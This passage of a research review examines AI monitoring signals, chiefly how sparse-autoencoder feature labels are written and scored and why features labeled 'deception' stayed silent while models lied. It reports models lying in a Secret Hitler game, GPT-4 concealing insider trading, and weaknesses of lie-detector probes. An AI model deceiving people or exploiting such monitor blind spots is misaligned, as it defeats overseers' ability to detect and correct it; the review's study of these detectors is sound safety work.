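| Confidence, with a reason on request | 82% | 78 |

Here trust and accuracy rose together, as they should. Suppose an analyst reads that an alert would have had low priority if the sender were not on a list of known threats. The analyst can check that list. Correll's full dashboard offered no similar way to check the model.

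The experiment was small, and the author works for a company that sells security software. There was no group without explanations, and the paper doesn't separate out the cases in which the AI was wrong, so the results don't show whether people resisted bad advice. The paper advises against labels such as "High Risk / Low Risk", saying they lead to hasty decisions, but the experiment didn't test this because it deliberately used continuous scales.

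Even an accurate confidence score doesn't tell an analyst what to do. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, link the score to the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the probability that an alert is a real attack, closing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed attack. Investigating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Investigating is therefore the cheaper choice when

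*p* ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for investigating an alert is a 1/11 chance of an attack, or about 9%. An alert with a 30% chance of being an attack is well worth investigating, although many people would call 30% "low". In Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation, investigating only alerts that scored at least 70% led to many more missed attacks. But the 70% was an assumption about how analysts behave, and the simulation used fixed rules for every decision. Nobody has yet tested whether real analysts who see the lower threshold would act on it.

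## How names for a language model's features are written and scored

In the earlier cases, people chose the labels and knew what each signal was meant to show. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces features without anyone choosing what they will show, and a single SAE can produce between a hundred thousand and ten million of them. That is far too many for people to name, so researchers have one language model write the labels and another score them.

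A developer who wants to monitor a chatbot for deception can search the feature labels for that word and put a matching feature on a dashboard. The operator needs to know whether the feature becomes active when the chatbot deceives someone, but the usual scores mostly measure whether the label fits the texts on which the feature is active.

### From activations to a label

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open AI models, described the procedure in a 2024 blog post. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model and its SAE and record which words activate each feature. They then collect passages in which a feature was active and bracket the words that activated it. For one feature, the bracketed words included "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". A language model reads the passages and writes a short description of what they have in common,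 called an auto-interpretation label. In this case, the label would be something like "idioms".

EleutherAI estimated that using this method with an open model to label 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small early language model, would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

A labeling model given only the passages with the strongest activations tends to write labels that are too narrow and fit the weaker activations badly. Passages from the whole range of activations produce labels that fit better across that range. Giving the labeling model more help did little to improve the labels. For example, they became vaguer when EleutherAI had the model reason step by step.

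Some features can't be labeled just by reading the passages that activate them. One was active on a mix of prepositions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation marks with no visible pattern. Its effect on the model's output was much clearer, because it made words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next.

Different labeling models also often give the same feature contradictory labels, according to *DECODE* (2026), a study of how this process fails. Researchers have no list of correct labels, so they judge a label by how well it predicts the feature's activity.

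### Detection and fuzzing scores

In the original method, called simulation, another language model reads the label and predicts how active the feature will be on every word of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Predicting every word is slow and expensive.

A detection score comes from an easier task, in which the judge receives the label and several whole passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. For each feature, EleutherAI's version used 50 passages that activated it, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random passages that did not.

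Fuzzing tests whether a label identifies the words that activated the feature. Each passage has some words in brackets, and the judge decides whether they are the right ones. EleutherAI used 50 passages with correct brackets and 20 with brackets around the wrong words.

A judge who answered "yes" to all 70 passages in either test would be right 71% of the time. Researchers avoid rewarding this by averaging the judge's accuracy on the two kinds of passage:

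balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of "yes" passages judged correctly + share of "no" passages judged correctly)

The judge who always answers "yes" gets ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as guessing.

The average of the detection and fuzzing scores agrees fairly well with the score from simulation, the older method, with a correlation of 0.61. But EleutherAI found that the judge was very bad at rejecting wrongly bracketed words, even though those words were chosen at random, so a low fuzzing score may result from the judge's errors rather than a poor label.

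Short descriptions are hard to apply to texts accurately. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure 89 properties of texts in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, such as whether a headline was "posed as a question". They measured some by searching for patterns of words and others by asking a language-model judge. In a check of individual texts, only 47 of the 89 measurements tracked the property they were meant to measure. One judge marked 99% of jokes as "cheap or overused". These properties were not SAE features, but a judge does the same kind of work in a detection test.

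### When the named thing is present and the feature is silent

The most serious weakness of these scores for a safety monitor is that a label can be too broad and still score well. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on the name "Tom" only when it follows the word "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the labeling model will probably write something like "the name Tom", and that label will get a perfect score because the test passages come from the same data.

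More varied data might not expose the mistake. Suppose a collection has a million passages, 1,000 of which contain "Tom", and "Hello" comes before "Tom" in 50 of those.

| | Feature active | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" present | 50 | 950 |
| "Tom" absent | 0 | 999,000 |

A detection test uses the 50 active passages and 20 random silent ones. "Tom" appears in fewer than one in a thousand of the silent passages, so there is a 98% chance that none of the 20 contains it. The judge would then see "Tom" in every active passage and in no silent one, and the label would score 100%, even though the feature is silent for 950 of the 1,000 passages in the full collection that contain "Tom".

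Recall and precision change places here, depending on which way the prediction runs. The researcher uses the label to predict the feature. The label "Tom" has a recall of 100%, because "Tom" is present in all 50 active passages, and a precision of 5%, because the feature is active in only 50 of the 1,000 passages with "Tom". The operator uses the feature to detect the thing on the label, so

precision of the label = share of "Tom" passages with the feature active = recall of the monitor

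As a monitor for "Tom", this feature has a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%, so it never raises a false alarm but misses 95% of cases. The lack of false alarms would make an operator trust it. EleutherAI noted in 2024 that detection and simulation both favor recall over precision, and that random passages are a weak test of precision. For an operator, this means the scores are weakest as evidence about missed cases. A feature labeled "deception" can have a high score and still be inactive during most lies, and researchers have found features with that label that stayed inactive while a model lied.

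Labels can also be too narrow. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't". If its label mentions only "don't", its activity after "won't" will look like a false alarm to the operator.

Broad labels are easy to find on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and their labels. One feature there had a label about English negative contractions ending in "n't". *SAGE* (2025) describes a system that tests such labels by writing new sentences and measuring the feature's response. The feature did not respond to "won't" or "don't", but it did respond to "can't".

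*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a second example. GPT-5 had labeled a feature in Llama 3.1 as third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in "-s". The feature had zero activation on a sentence written to fit that label, in which an analyst "checks" figures, "signs" a report and "sends" it on. It activated strongly on a list of invented film titles, such as "The Dog Hates Mondays", and a better label was "titles of films that include the word 'Hates'".

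GPT-5's mistake was natural, since "hates" is a third-person singular verb ending in "-s". The label may have been true of every passage GPT-5 was given. Those passages were also not the best ones for labeling the feature, because the list of film titles activated it about four times as strongly as anything in Neuronpedia's records.

### One label for 101 features

An accurate label can also fail to identify its feature when many other features have the same label. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) looked for this problem in labels that experts had written by hand for an earlier project on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The researchers on that project had been able to study each feature's activity in detail.

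The 722 features had only 235 different labels. Most of the features (593, or 82.1%) shared a label with at least one other, and 291 shared one with at least nine others. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features at many layers of the two models. "Plural animate nouns" belonged to another 36.

McCann measures how much a label narrows down the choice of feature in bits. One bit of information halves the number of candidates. Picking out one feature from 722 takes

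log₂ 722 ≈ 9.50 bits

A label used only once supplies all of this, because it leaves one candidate. "Plural nouns" leaves 101 candidates, so anyone who reads it still needs log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits to find the right one. The average shortfall is the sum over all the labels, where *n* is the number of features that share a label:

average bits still missing = Σ (*n* / 722) × log₂ *n* ≈ 2.85

The labels therefore supply 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of the information needed to identify one of the 722 features. On average, reading the label is like narrowing the choice to 2^2.85 ≈ 7 features.

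The shortfall varies widely around that average. The label "Plural nouns" alone contributes (101 / 722) × 6.66 ≈ 0.93 bits, about a third of the total, while 129 features have a label that no other feature shares.

The experts knew that many of their labels were incomplete. They added notes to 70 features, and 39 of the notes contained qualifications such as "mainly" or "sometimes". The notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing and several languages. In one note, an expert described a feature as active mainly in a certain grammatical position and added "not sure if spurious". But the labels average only three words, and someone who sees a label without its note misses these details and qualifications.

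The 82.1% figure is probably not typical. Nearly all the most common labels are about singular and plural nouns or the verbs that go with them, so the project evidently concentrated on one area of grammar. A random sample of features would probably share labels less often. McCann expects automatic labels to be worse than the experts' because language models have less information and tend to write the same kind of short phrase, but he did not test any automatic labels.

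He, Zhao and colleagues compared automatic labels using a different measure. For 2,000 features from Llama 3.1, they measured how often features that were unlike each other inside the model had received similar descriptions. The rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7% for their own. These figures can't be compared with McCann's, which count identical labels, but they suggest that much of the overlap between labels comes from vague writing, which a better labeling model can reduce.

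A shared label is not always a problem. As McCann acknowledges, a model may represent the same thing at several layers, and a monitor could then use any of those features. Shared labels become dangerous when each feature covers only part of what the label names. If one "plural nouns" feature responds to algebra and another to scientific writing, finding either one inactive is little evidence that a text contains no plural nouns. Someone who turns down one feature to stop a behavior may also leave dozens of others with the same label unchanged.

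### Discrimination scoring

A detection test can't reveal shared labels because it examines one feature at a time. McCann proves that if two features have the same label and are active on the same test passages, their detection scores must be identical, because the scores are calculated from the same inputs. The condition is strict, but features that merely resemble each other will tend to get similar scores. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" shows that the label predicts one feature well, but it may predict the other 100 features with that label just as well.

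McCann proposes a discrimination score, which measures whether a label can tell a feature apart from its closest neighbors. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the features whose activity is most similar to that of the feature being tested, for example the nearest eight. Similarity is the number of texts on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is.
2. For each neighbor, choose a text that activates only the tested feature and another that activates only the neighbor.
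3. Give the judge the tested feature's label and ask how likely the feature is to be active on each text.
4. Repeat with more pairs and count how often the judge gives the higher probability to the right text.

Suppose one feature responds to plural nouns in algebra and its neighbor responds to plural nouns in recipes. The judge compares a text about "the roots of these equations" with one about "the onions". The label "plural nouns" fits both, so the judge will guess right about half the time. With the label "plural nouns in algebra", the judge should be right nearly every time.

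This tests precision much better than random passages do, because the neighbors supply the difficult cases. In the earlier example, a feature that responded to "Tom" after "Goodbye" would show that the label "Tom" is too broad. But the test works only if the SAE contains such a neighbor. If no feature responds to the other 950 uses of "Tom", no pair will include them, and the broad label could still get a high score.

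Discrimination scoring also takes more computation. McCann estimates that using eight neighbors and four pairs for each takes about 32 times as much as detection scoring. He suggests a correction that needs less computation, which divides the detection score by the number of features with the same label. The score for "plural nouns" would fall from 0.95 to 0.95 / 101, or about 0.009. This correction is too crude to be much use as a measure of quality, because it makes one feature's score depend on how the others are labeled, and a labeling model could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural" for some of them. McCann has not yet tried discrimination scoring on real features, so it is unknown how many existing labels would pass.

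### High scores for untrained models

A language model starts with random weights and learns from text during training. An untrained model has learned nothing, so its features should not represent ideas such as deception. If labels for those features still score well, a high score can't be evidence that a feature represents an idea the model has learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models ranging from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. They then had a language model label 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, the fuzzing scores were similar for the ordinary and random models. The gap was clearer for the smallest models and narrowed for the largest.

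The scores did fall to about chance in one condition, where Heap and colleagues represented each word with new random numbers every time it appeared, so the numbers for "dog" in one sentence were unrelated to those for "dog" in the next.

That result suggests why the other random models did so well. Even an untrained network usually receives the same numbers each time the word "dog" appears, and enough of that pattern survives for an SAE to find a feature that is active on "dog". The label "the word dog" then gets a high score because it describes the feature accurately. Features in the random models tended to respond to one word or a few, at every layer. In the trained models, features at later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract.

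The scores for the random models were accurate. They measure whether a label matches a feature's activity, and a simple feature is easy to match. This becomes dangerous in a monitor when a simple feature is named after a more complex concept. For example, a labeling model might use the label "deception" for a feature that responds to words such as "lie" and "liar". Random passages rarely contain either these words or actual deception, so the label's detection score would probably be high. But the feature might well fail to activate when a chatbot lies to a customer, because people who lie seldom use the word.

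An average over many features can also hide weak labels on the most important ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) separated out the dominant features, a small group that carries most of what an SAE represents. On a test in which judges ranked texts, the labels of these features scored 11.8 percentage points lower than the rest in one SAE and 9.5 points lower in another. An ordinary yes-or-no test of the same features showed almost no difference. The paper picked these two SAEs because they had this weakness, so the results show that the usual test can miss it but not how common it is.

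Another comparison is more favorable to SAEs. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) used features of Llama 3.1 to predict the outcomes of clinical trials, and kept only features whose names passed a test. Replacing the SAE's dictionary with random directions inside the same trained model, or with the model's individual neurons, cut the share of features that could be named by about half. Training an SAE therefore helps find features that can be named. This comparison addresses a different question from Heap's, because Shen tested only a trained model.

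### How good the better labels are

Dugan and colleagues checked some of their labels by having language models turn each one into a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. They could then count how often the feature was active on text that matched and inactive on text that didn't. About half the labels were almost perfect, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of at least 99.5%. The other half were too broad, some slightly and some badly.

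This was an informal check of a subset of features, and it probably favored simple ones. Dugan and colleagues were studying features that help distinguish AI-written text from human writing, and many of these respond to specific text, such as the word "thorough" or a closing parenthesis followed by a period. A search pattern can find every instance of text like this, which it can't do for lies.

The researchers also tested labels by changing the text. They had a language model rewrite documents to remove only what a feature's label described, then recorded whether the AI-text detector's output moved in the direction the feature's weight predicted. For academic peer reviews, it did so for 89% to 99% of features, depending on the detector version. For a more varied collection of texts, the range was 60% to 81%. When the output moved as predicted, the label had probably identified something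 the detector used. This is stronger evidence than a detection score because the rewriting creates new cases, as an auditor does by changing only the race in a defendant's file.

Newer methods produce better labels. He, Zhao and colleagues trained a model called SAEExplainer to label features. They had it propose several labels for a feature, generated texts from each label, and rewarded the labels whose texts activated the feature. They then compared its labels for new features with Neuronpedia's at two layers in each of three models. The table shows how often texts written from a label activated the feature.

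| Label written by | Lowest of six layers | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (the default) | 16% | 38% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 54% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 56% | 43% |
| SAEExplainer | 27% | 58% | 49% |

This measure is close to what an operator needs, because it starts with the thing a label names and tests whether the feature responds. Replacing the default labels raised the average from 27% to 49% without any change to the features, so those labels cause a large part of the problem. But even with the best labels, about half the texts failed to trigger the feature.

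SAEExplainer also had an advantage in this comparison, because its training rewarded almost the same thing that the comparison measured. A labeling model can raise its score by describing only the most reliable trigger, such as film titles with "Hates", and omitting other texts that activate the feature. On a separate test of how well labels picked out activating texts, SAEExplainer usually did best, but GPT-5 and Claude beat it at one of the six layers.

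Models can also learn to describe their own features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 on Neuronpedia's labels and tested it on features it had not seen. In the simulation test, its labels had an average correlation of 0.45 or 0.46 with the features' real activity, depending on the training method. Neuronpedia's own labels did slightly worse, at 0.43. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in a feature's activity, so both sets of labels leave most of it unexplained.

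The simplest improvement is to discard names that fail a test. Shen gave a second language model only a feature's name and had it predict which passages the feature was active on, using passages that had not been used to name it. He kept names that scored at least 0.7 on the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guesses. Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 (16%) passed. The standard is demanding, and some of the rejected names were probably useful, but a dashboard without the filter would have displayed all 11,082 in the same way.

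Passing such a test supports a name only for the kind of text tested. Shen's passages came from clinical trial protocols, so a name that passed might not be accurate for a chatbot's conversations, just as some names that are accurate for English text fail for Serbian.

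## Features named "deception" that stayed silent during lies

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. Those that might matter for safety included features for secrecy, manipulation, "treacherous turns" and hiding one's strength. The researchers cautioned that a model can represent lies without telling any, and that they had not shown any of these features to be useful for safety.

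The texts that strongly activated the "treacherous turns" feature included complaints about companies that change course after a takeover and prosecutors who go back on their word. These texts describe betrayal by others, which is different from Claude betraying its user. Templeton and colleagues did examine one case in which Claude itself said something untrue. When they asked it to forget a word, it claimed that it had, although it can't do so. Among the features active just before this answer, they noticed one labeled "internal conflicts and dilemmas". When they raised it to twice its maximum, Claude admitted that it could not forget the word and revealed it. Searching the labels for "deception" would not have turned up this feature.

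### A game that rewards lying

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested features with deception labels while models were lying. It used a version of the party game Secret Hitler in which a minority team wins at once if the players elect its hidden leader president. The researchers wrote a transcript of the first five rounds and gave the model the leader's part in the sixth. Three players have just nominated it, and two players demand to know which side it is on. An honest answer would probably lose the game. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the new president can pardon an offender.

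The game provides independent test cases because the researchers assigned the model's role and can tell that it is lying without looking at any feature. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. Claude Opus 4 promised to answer "directly and honestly" and then claimed to belong to the other team.

"At least once" is a weak standard when the number of games per model ranges from 2 to 30. If a model lies in a share *p* of its games, the chance of at least one lie in *n* games is

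1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that lies in a fifth of its games has a 36% chance of lying at least once in 2 games and a 99.9% chance in 30. The reported rates ranged from 100% for leading commercial models to 2 games in 10 for Grok 3. The prompt also includes an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win", so the game doesn't measure how often models lie without such encouragement, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge. But testing the labels requires only some clear lies, and the game produced plenty.

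The researchers then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, for feature labels containing words such as "deception" and "dishonesty". Four of the features were labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". All four were inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

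The secrecy feature might not be a reliable warning sign either, because every player in this game has a secret role and the feature might be just as active when a player tells the truth. One way to test this would be to give the model the same transcript with a different role, so that "I am a Liberal" is true, and see whether the feature stops activating. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report such a comparison, or how often any of the features was active in honest games. They also give no activation rates for the silent features, though an appendix describes two of them as "consistently flagged", which may only mean that the keyword search kept finding them.

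They got similar results with lies from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stockbroker and hid its insider trading from its managers. Gemma was only reading GPT-4's lies, which makes the features' silence harder to interpret. Reading can be enough for detection, though. *AgentDecept* fed transcripts from Gemini through GLM-4.7-Flash, and a probe on GLM-4.7-Flash's activations still detected falsification.

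### Turning the features down

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lies by turning features down. They used another model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a tool from the company Goodfire that sets a feature anywhere from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (maximum). They hand-picked more than 100 features related to deception, lying, scheming, identity and similar ideas. They also renamed the teams Snails and Slugs to avoid political associations.

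With the features labeled as deception turned all the way down, Llama still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. It lied with the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to either −1 or +1. Adjusting the features sometimes changed the wording of the lie and sometimes made the output incoherent. By contrast, suppressing "Bananas and banana-related concepts" stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

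The banana result shows that the tool can work, but it is an easier test. A model can avoid mentioning bananas by avoiding a few words. The lie "I am a Snail" contains no words specific to lying, and it would be true if the model had a different role. To stop the lie, the intervention has to change how the model uses information about its role in a game it has been told to win.

There were three exceptions:

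- Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but made the model much less coherent.
- Raising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.
- Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise got honest answers.

The second exception is a problem for anyone choosing features by name, since nobody trying to make a model confess would try a feature about articles and linking words. The third suggests that at least one deception label had some connection with lying. It also shows why features need testing in both directions, since a feature that can make a model lie may not be able to stop it from lying.

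The features that stayed silent during lies were in Gemma, and the ones that had no effect on lying when steered were in Llama. No feature went through both tests, so the results don't show that any single feature is silent during lies and also has no effect on them.

Steering can also fail for reasons unrelated to the label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated some of Anthropic's steering work on a smaller Llama model. The basic method worked, and turning up a coffee feature changed the model's favorite drink from a margarita to coffee. But the results depended on the layer, the context and the steering strength. Turning up a tennis feature to strength 1 changed the model's favorite sport from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at strength 2. Someone who tested only strength 1 might have decided that the label was wrong.

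Another feature, labeled "references to coffee", actually responded to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". They picked their examples by hand and did not estimate how common such failures are. They point out that when a feature doesn't work as expected, it is hard to tell whether it has the wrong label, mixes several concepts or doesn't steer well. Any of these problems could apply to the features in the Secret Agenda game.

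*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), published a month after DeLeeuw's study, suggests that deception labels are sometimes meaningful. It also steered Goodfire's features in Llama 3.3 70B, choosing ones related to deception and role-play. In nearly every category of factual question, answers were more truthful with these features suppressed than with them amplified. Part of that gap could come from amplification making answers worse rather than suppression making them better, but either way the features affected truthfulness. Steering strongly affected the model's answers about its own consciousness at settings between 0.4 and 0.6 in either direction. DeLeeuw and colleagues might have learned more from gentler settings, since they mainly describe results at the ends of the scale, where one feature, "Deceptive or manipulative tricks",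 made the output incoherent at +1.

Researchers can also reduce lying without using feature names. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B a fact and a reason to hide it, and collected honest and deceptive answers. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer gives a direction for pushing the model toward or away from deception. Pushing it away turned 97% of fabrications into honest answers when the direction came from instructed lies, and 86% when it came from spontaneous ones. These percentages fit 28 and 25 cases out of 29, which suggests a small sample.

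Luikham also pushed the model in random directions, which turned 35% of the fabrications into honest answers. Since even random changes can stop a lie, an occasional success like the one with three suppressed features is weak evidence that those features had anything to do with deception. A signal can also be useful for steering a model but almost useless for detecting deception. The directions that steered best came from the last word of the prompt, just before the model began its answer. At that point, a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, detected spontaneous deception with a balanced accuracy of only 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

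### Insider trading without labels

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and looked at overall patterns of activity. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. They sorted the responses into "engagement", where it made the trade, "helpful", where it found the trade but didn't make it, and refusal, which was the most common. A plot of the SAE activations showed engagement and refusal in visibly separate clusters. They conclude that unlabeled activations can help assess risk across many responses, though not yet control a model.

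The clusters are real, but they may have little to do with deception. A model that makes an illegal trade and reports it openly hasn't deceived anyone, but it would still count as "engagement". The features that best separated the two groups had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order contains quantities and trading commands, while a refusal usually doesn't, so the activations may be separating orders from refusals, which a simple text search could probably do too.

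A fairer test would compare two groups of responses that both make the trade, one that admits the inside tip and one that conceals it. It would also measure the error rate on new responses. The experiment ranked tens of thousands of features by how much they differed between its groups, and with only 149 prompts, some would differ considerably by chance.

The game tested whether particular features were active during a lie, while the trading experiment tested whether two very different kinds of response looked different inside the model. The results therefore can't be compared as a failure of labeled features and a success of unlabeled ones.

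### Why a deception feature might be silent

The simplest explanation is that the labels are wrong, or that they fit only text that discusses deception, which a labeling model can recognize more easily than a lie. The game's prompt complicates this explanation a little, because it describes "a game of trust, deception, and dangerous elections". A feature for discussion of deception might have been active on the prompt even if it was inactive during the lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report results for the prompt and the lie separately.

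The dictionary could also be the problem, since an SAE may have no single feature for something the model knows well. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE, which had 34 million features. The Gemma Scope dictionary used in the first round of the game tests had about 16,000. If none of these is specific to lying, the feature with the closest label will represent something else.

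The features may also have stayed silent because the model does not treat a move in a game as a lie. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. They argue it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is doing this or just following instructions within a fiction. In the Secret Agenda game there is nobody to deceive, because the researchers wrote the other players' lines in advance and already know the model's role.

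However, some models' written reasoning looks like deliberate deception, at least within the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included the observation that nobody could check its claim and a plan to "claim Liberal, hope they buy it". But the researchers did not examine Gemini's features.

Whether silence during role-play is a fault depends on what the operator wants. A company whose chatbot plays villains in children's stories would not want an alert for every wicked line. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view, at least for factual claims. It counts any answer that contradicts what the model says in its usual role, because a user who reads that the Moon landing was fake gets the same false information whatever the reason. An operator who sees "deception" on a dashboard can't tell from the word which definition applies.

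Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer questions as 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested eight probes from earlier work on the answers. Many of the probes failed, especially when true and false answers appeared under the same character's instructions. They failed partly because they had learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth. In one test, the model was told to give its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke that instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. Probes that had learned to detect obedience rated the wrong answer as the true one. Role-play is therefore a problem for signals that researchers fitted to labeled lies as well as for features they found by name.

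### Classifiers fitted to labeled lies

Comparing two classifiers can help separate the first two explanations. If a classifier trained on all of an SAE's features detects lies about as well as one trained on the model's raw activations, the SAE has kept most of the relevant information. The problem would then be choosing single features by their names.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) made this comparison in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, using Gemma 2 27B and a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 features. They trained classifiers on 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table shows the AUROC for the simplest classifier, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns show results for classifiers trained and tested on the same kind of lie, which serve as a ceiling.

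| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE features | Ceiling, raw | Ceiling, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, on instruction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE features did about as well as the raw activations in every row, so this dictionary lost little of the information a classifier could use. That makes a wrong or overly broad label a more likely explanation for the silent features, though Gemma Scope's smaller dictionaries could be worse. The dictionary may still have no single "deception" feature under another name, because a classifier can combine weak evidence from thousands of features. An operator watching one of those features would see very little.

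But both kinds of classifier were poor at detecting new kinds of lie. In the last row they did worse than guessing, so a light based on either would have come on more readily for honest answers than for lies. The ceilings are much higher but optimistic, because those classifiers read the model's activations after it was asked whether its last response was deceptive.

A detector with a high average score can have the same weakness. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on two Llama models. More than nine in ten of the lies in the test set were told on instruction. On the lies the models told without any added instruction, the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the model and the version of the detector. A company monitoring its chatbot would most want to catch these spontaneous lies.

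Luikham's results suggest that training on spontaneous lies is a partial remedy. Classifiers trained on them recognized instructed lies almost perfectly, but a classifier trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest answers identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. The two kinds of lie seem to overlap only partly inside the model. The cosine between their directions was about 0.5, where 1 means the directions are identical and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

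More varied training data also seems to help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on about 153,000 labeled transcripts, then ran the kind of comparison that the Secret Agenda study lacked. They compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, one of which had the goal and was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a classifier could not use topic or refusal to identify the lie. The best classifier separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold chosen on other data, it flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. Other differences in the two models' training could have contributed, but the classifier had learned from other material and scored the lying model higher.

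An operator can use figures like these to estimate how many flags would be right. If they held for a chatbot that lies in 2% of its conversations, as in the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, about 39% of the flags would be right. They might not hold, and the failures on spontaneous lies and role-play are good reasons to test the classifier again on the chatbot's own conversations. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report what share of lies or what share of honest answers activate the "deception and betrayal" feature, so an operator can't make this estimate for it.

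## Feature names that hold in English and fail in Serbian

A label can also become inaccurate when the language changes. Language models learn from far more English than any other language. A company might test a monitor in English, then use it on conversations in dozens of languages. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, gave a model the same sentences in several languages and scripts and checked whether its sparse autoencoder (SAE) features stayed active. Features with labels such as "diseases and conditions" were up to four times as likely to stop activating when a sentence was in Serbian as when it was reworded in English.

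### One language in two alphabets

If a feature responds to an English sentence but not to its translation, the cause could be the change in vocabulary, grammar or word order, or a slight change in meaning. Serbian allows a cleaner test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other by fixed rules. For example, the word for "book" is *knjiga* in Latin script and *књига* in Cyrillic. The two versions of a sentence have the same words in the same order, so if a feature responds to only one of them, the cause must be the script.

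A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and the Latin and Cyrillic spellings of a Serbian word have different tokens.

This test is harder in most languages because they have only one everyday script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used software to rewrite Hindi, Chinese and other languages in Latin letters. The features most specific to each language mostly changed. But a model has probably seen little text in the spelling such software produces, so unfamiliarity could explain part of the change. These features also identify a language, so they might well depend on its script, whereas a feature for diseases should not.

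### Features that respond to meaning

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection for testing translation software. The sentences come from news, educational and travel sites, and each was available in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 then reworded the English sentences and translated the new versions into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers checked that each rewording kept the meaning and sounded natural, and corrected 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian. The main Serbian results don't depend on these corrections, because they use the original sentences.

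The main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with public SAEs. Karne recorded which features were active at the last token of each sentence, then measured the overlap between versions:

overlap = features active on both versions / features active on at least one

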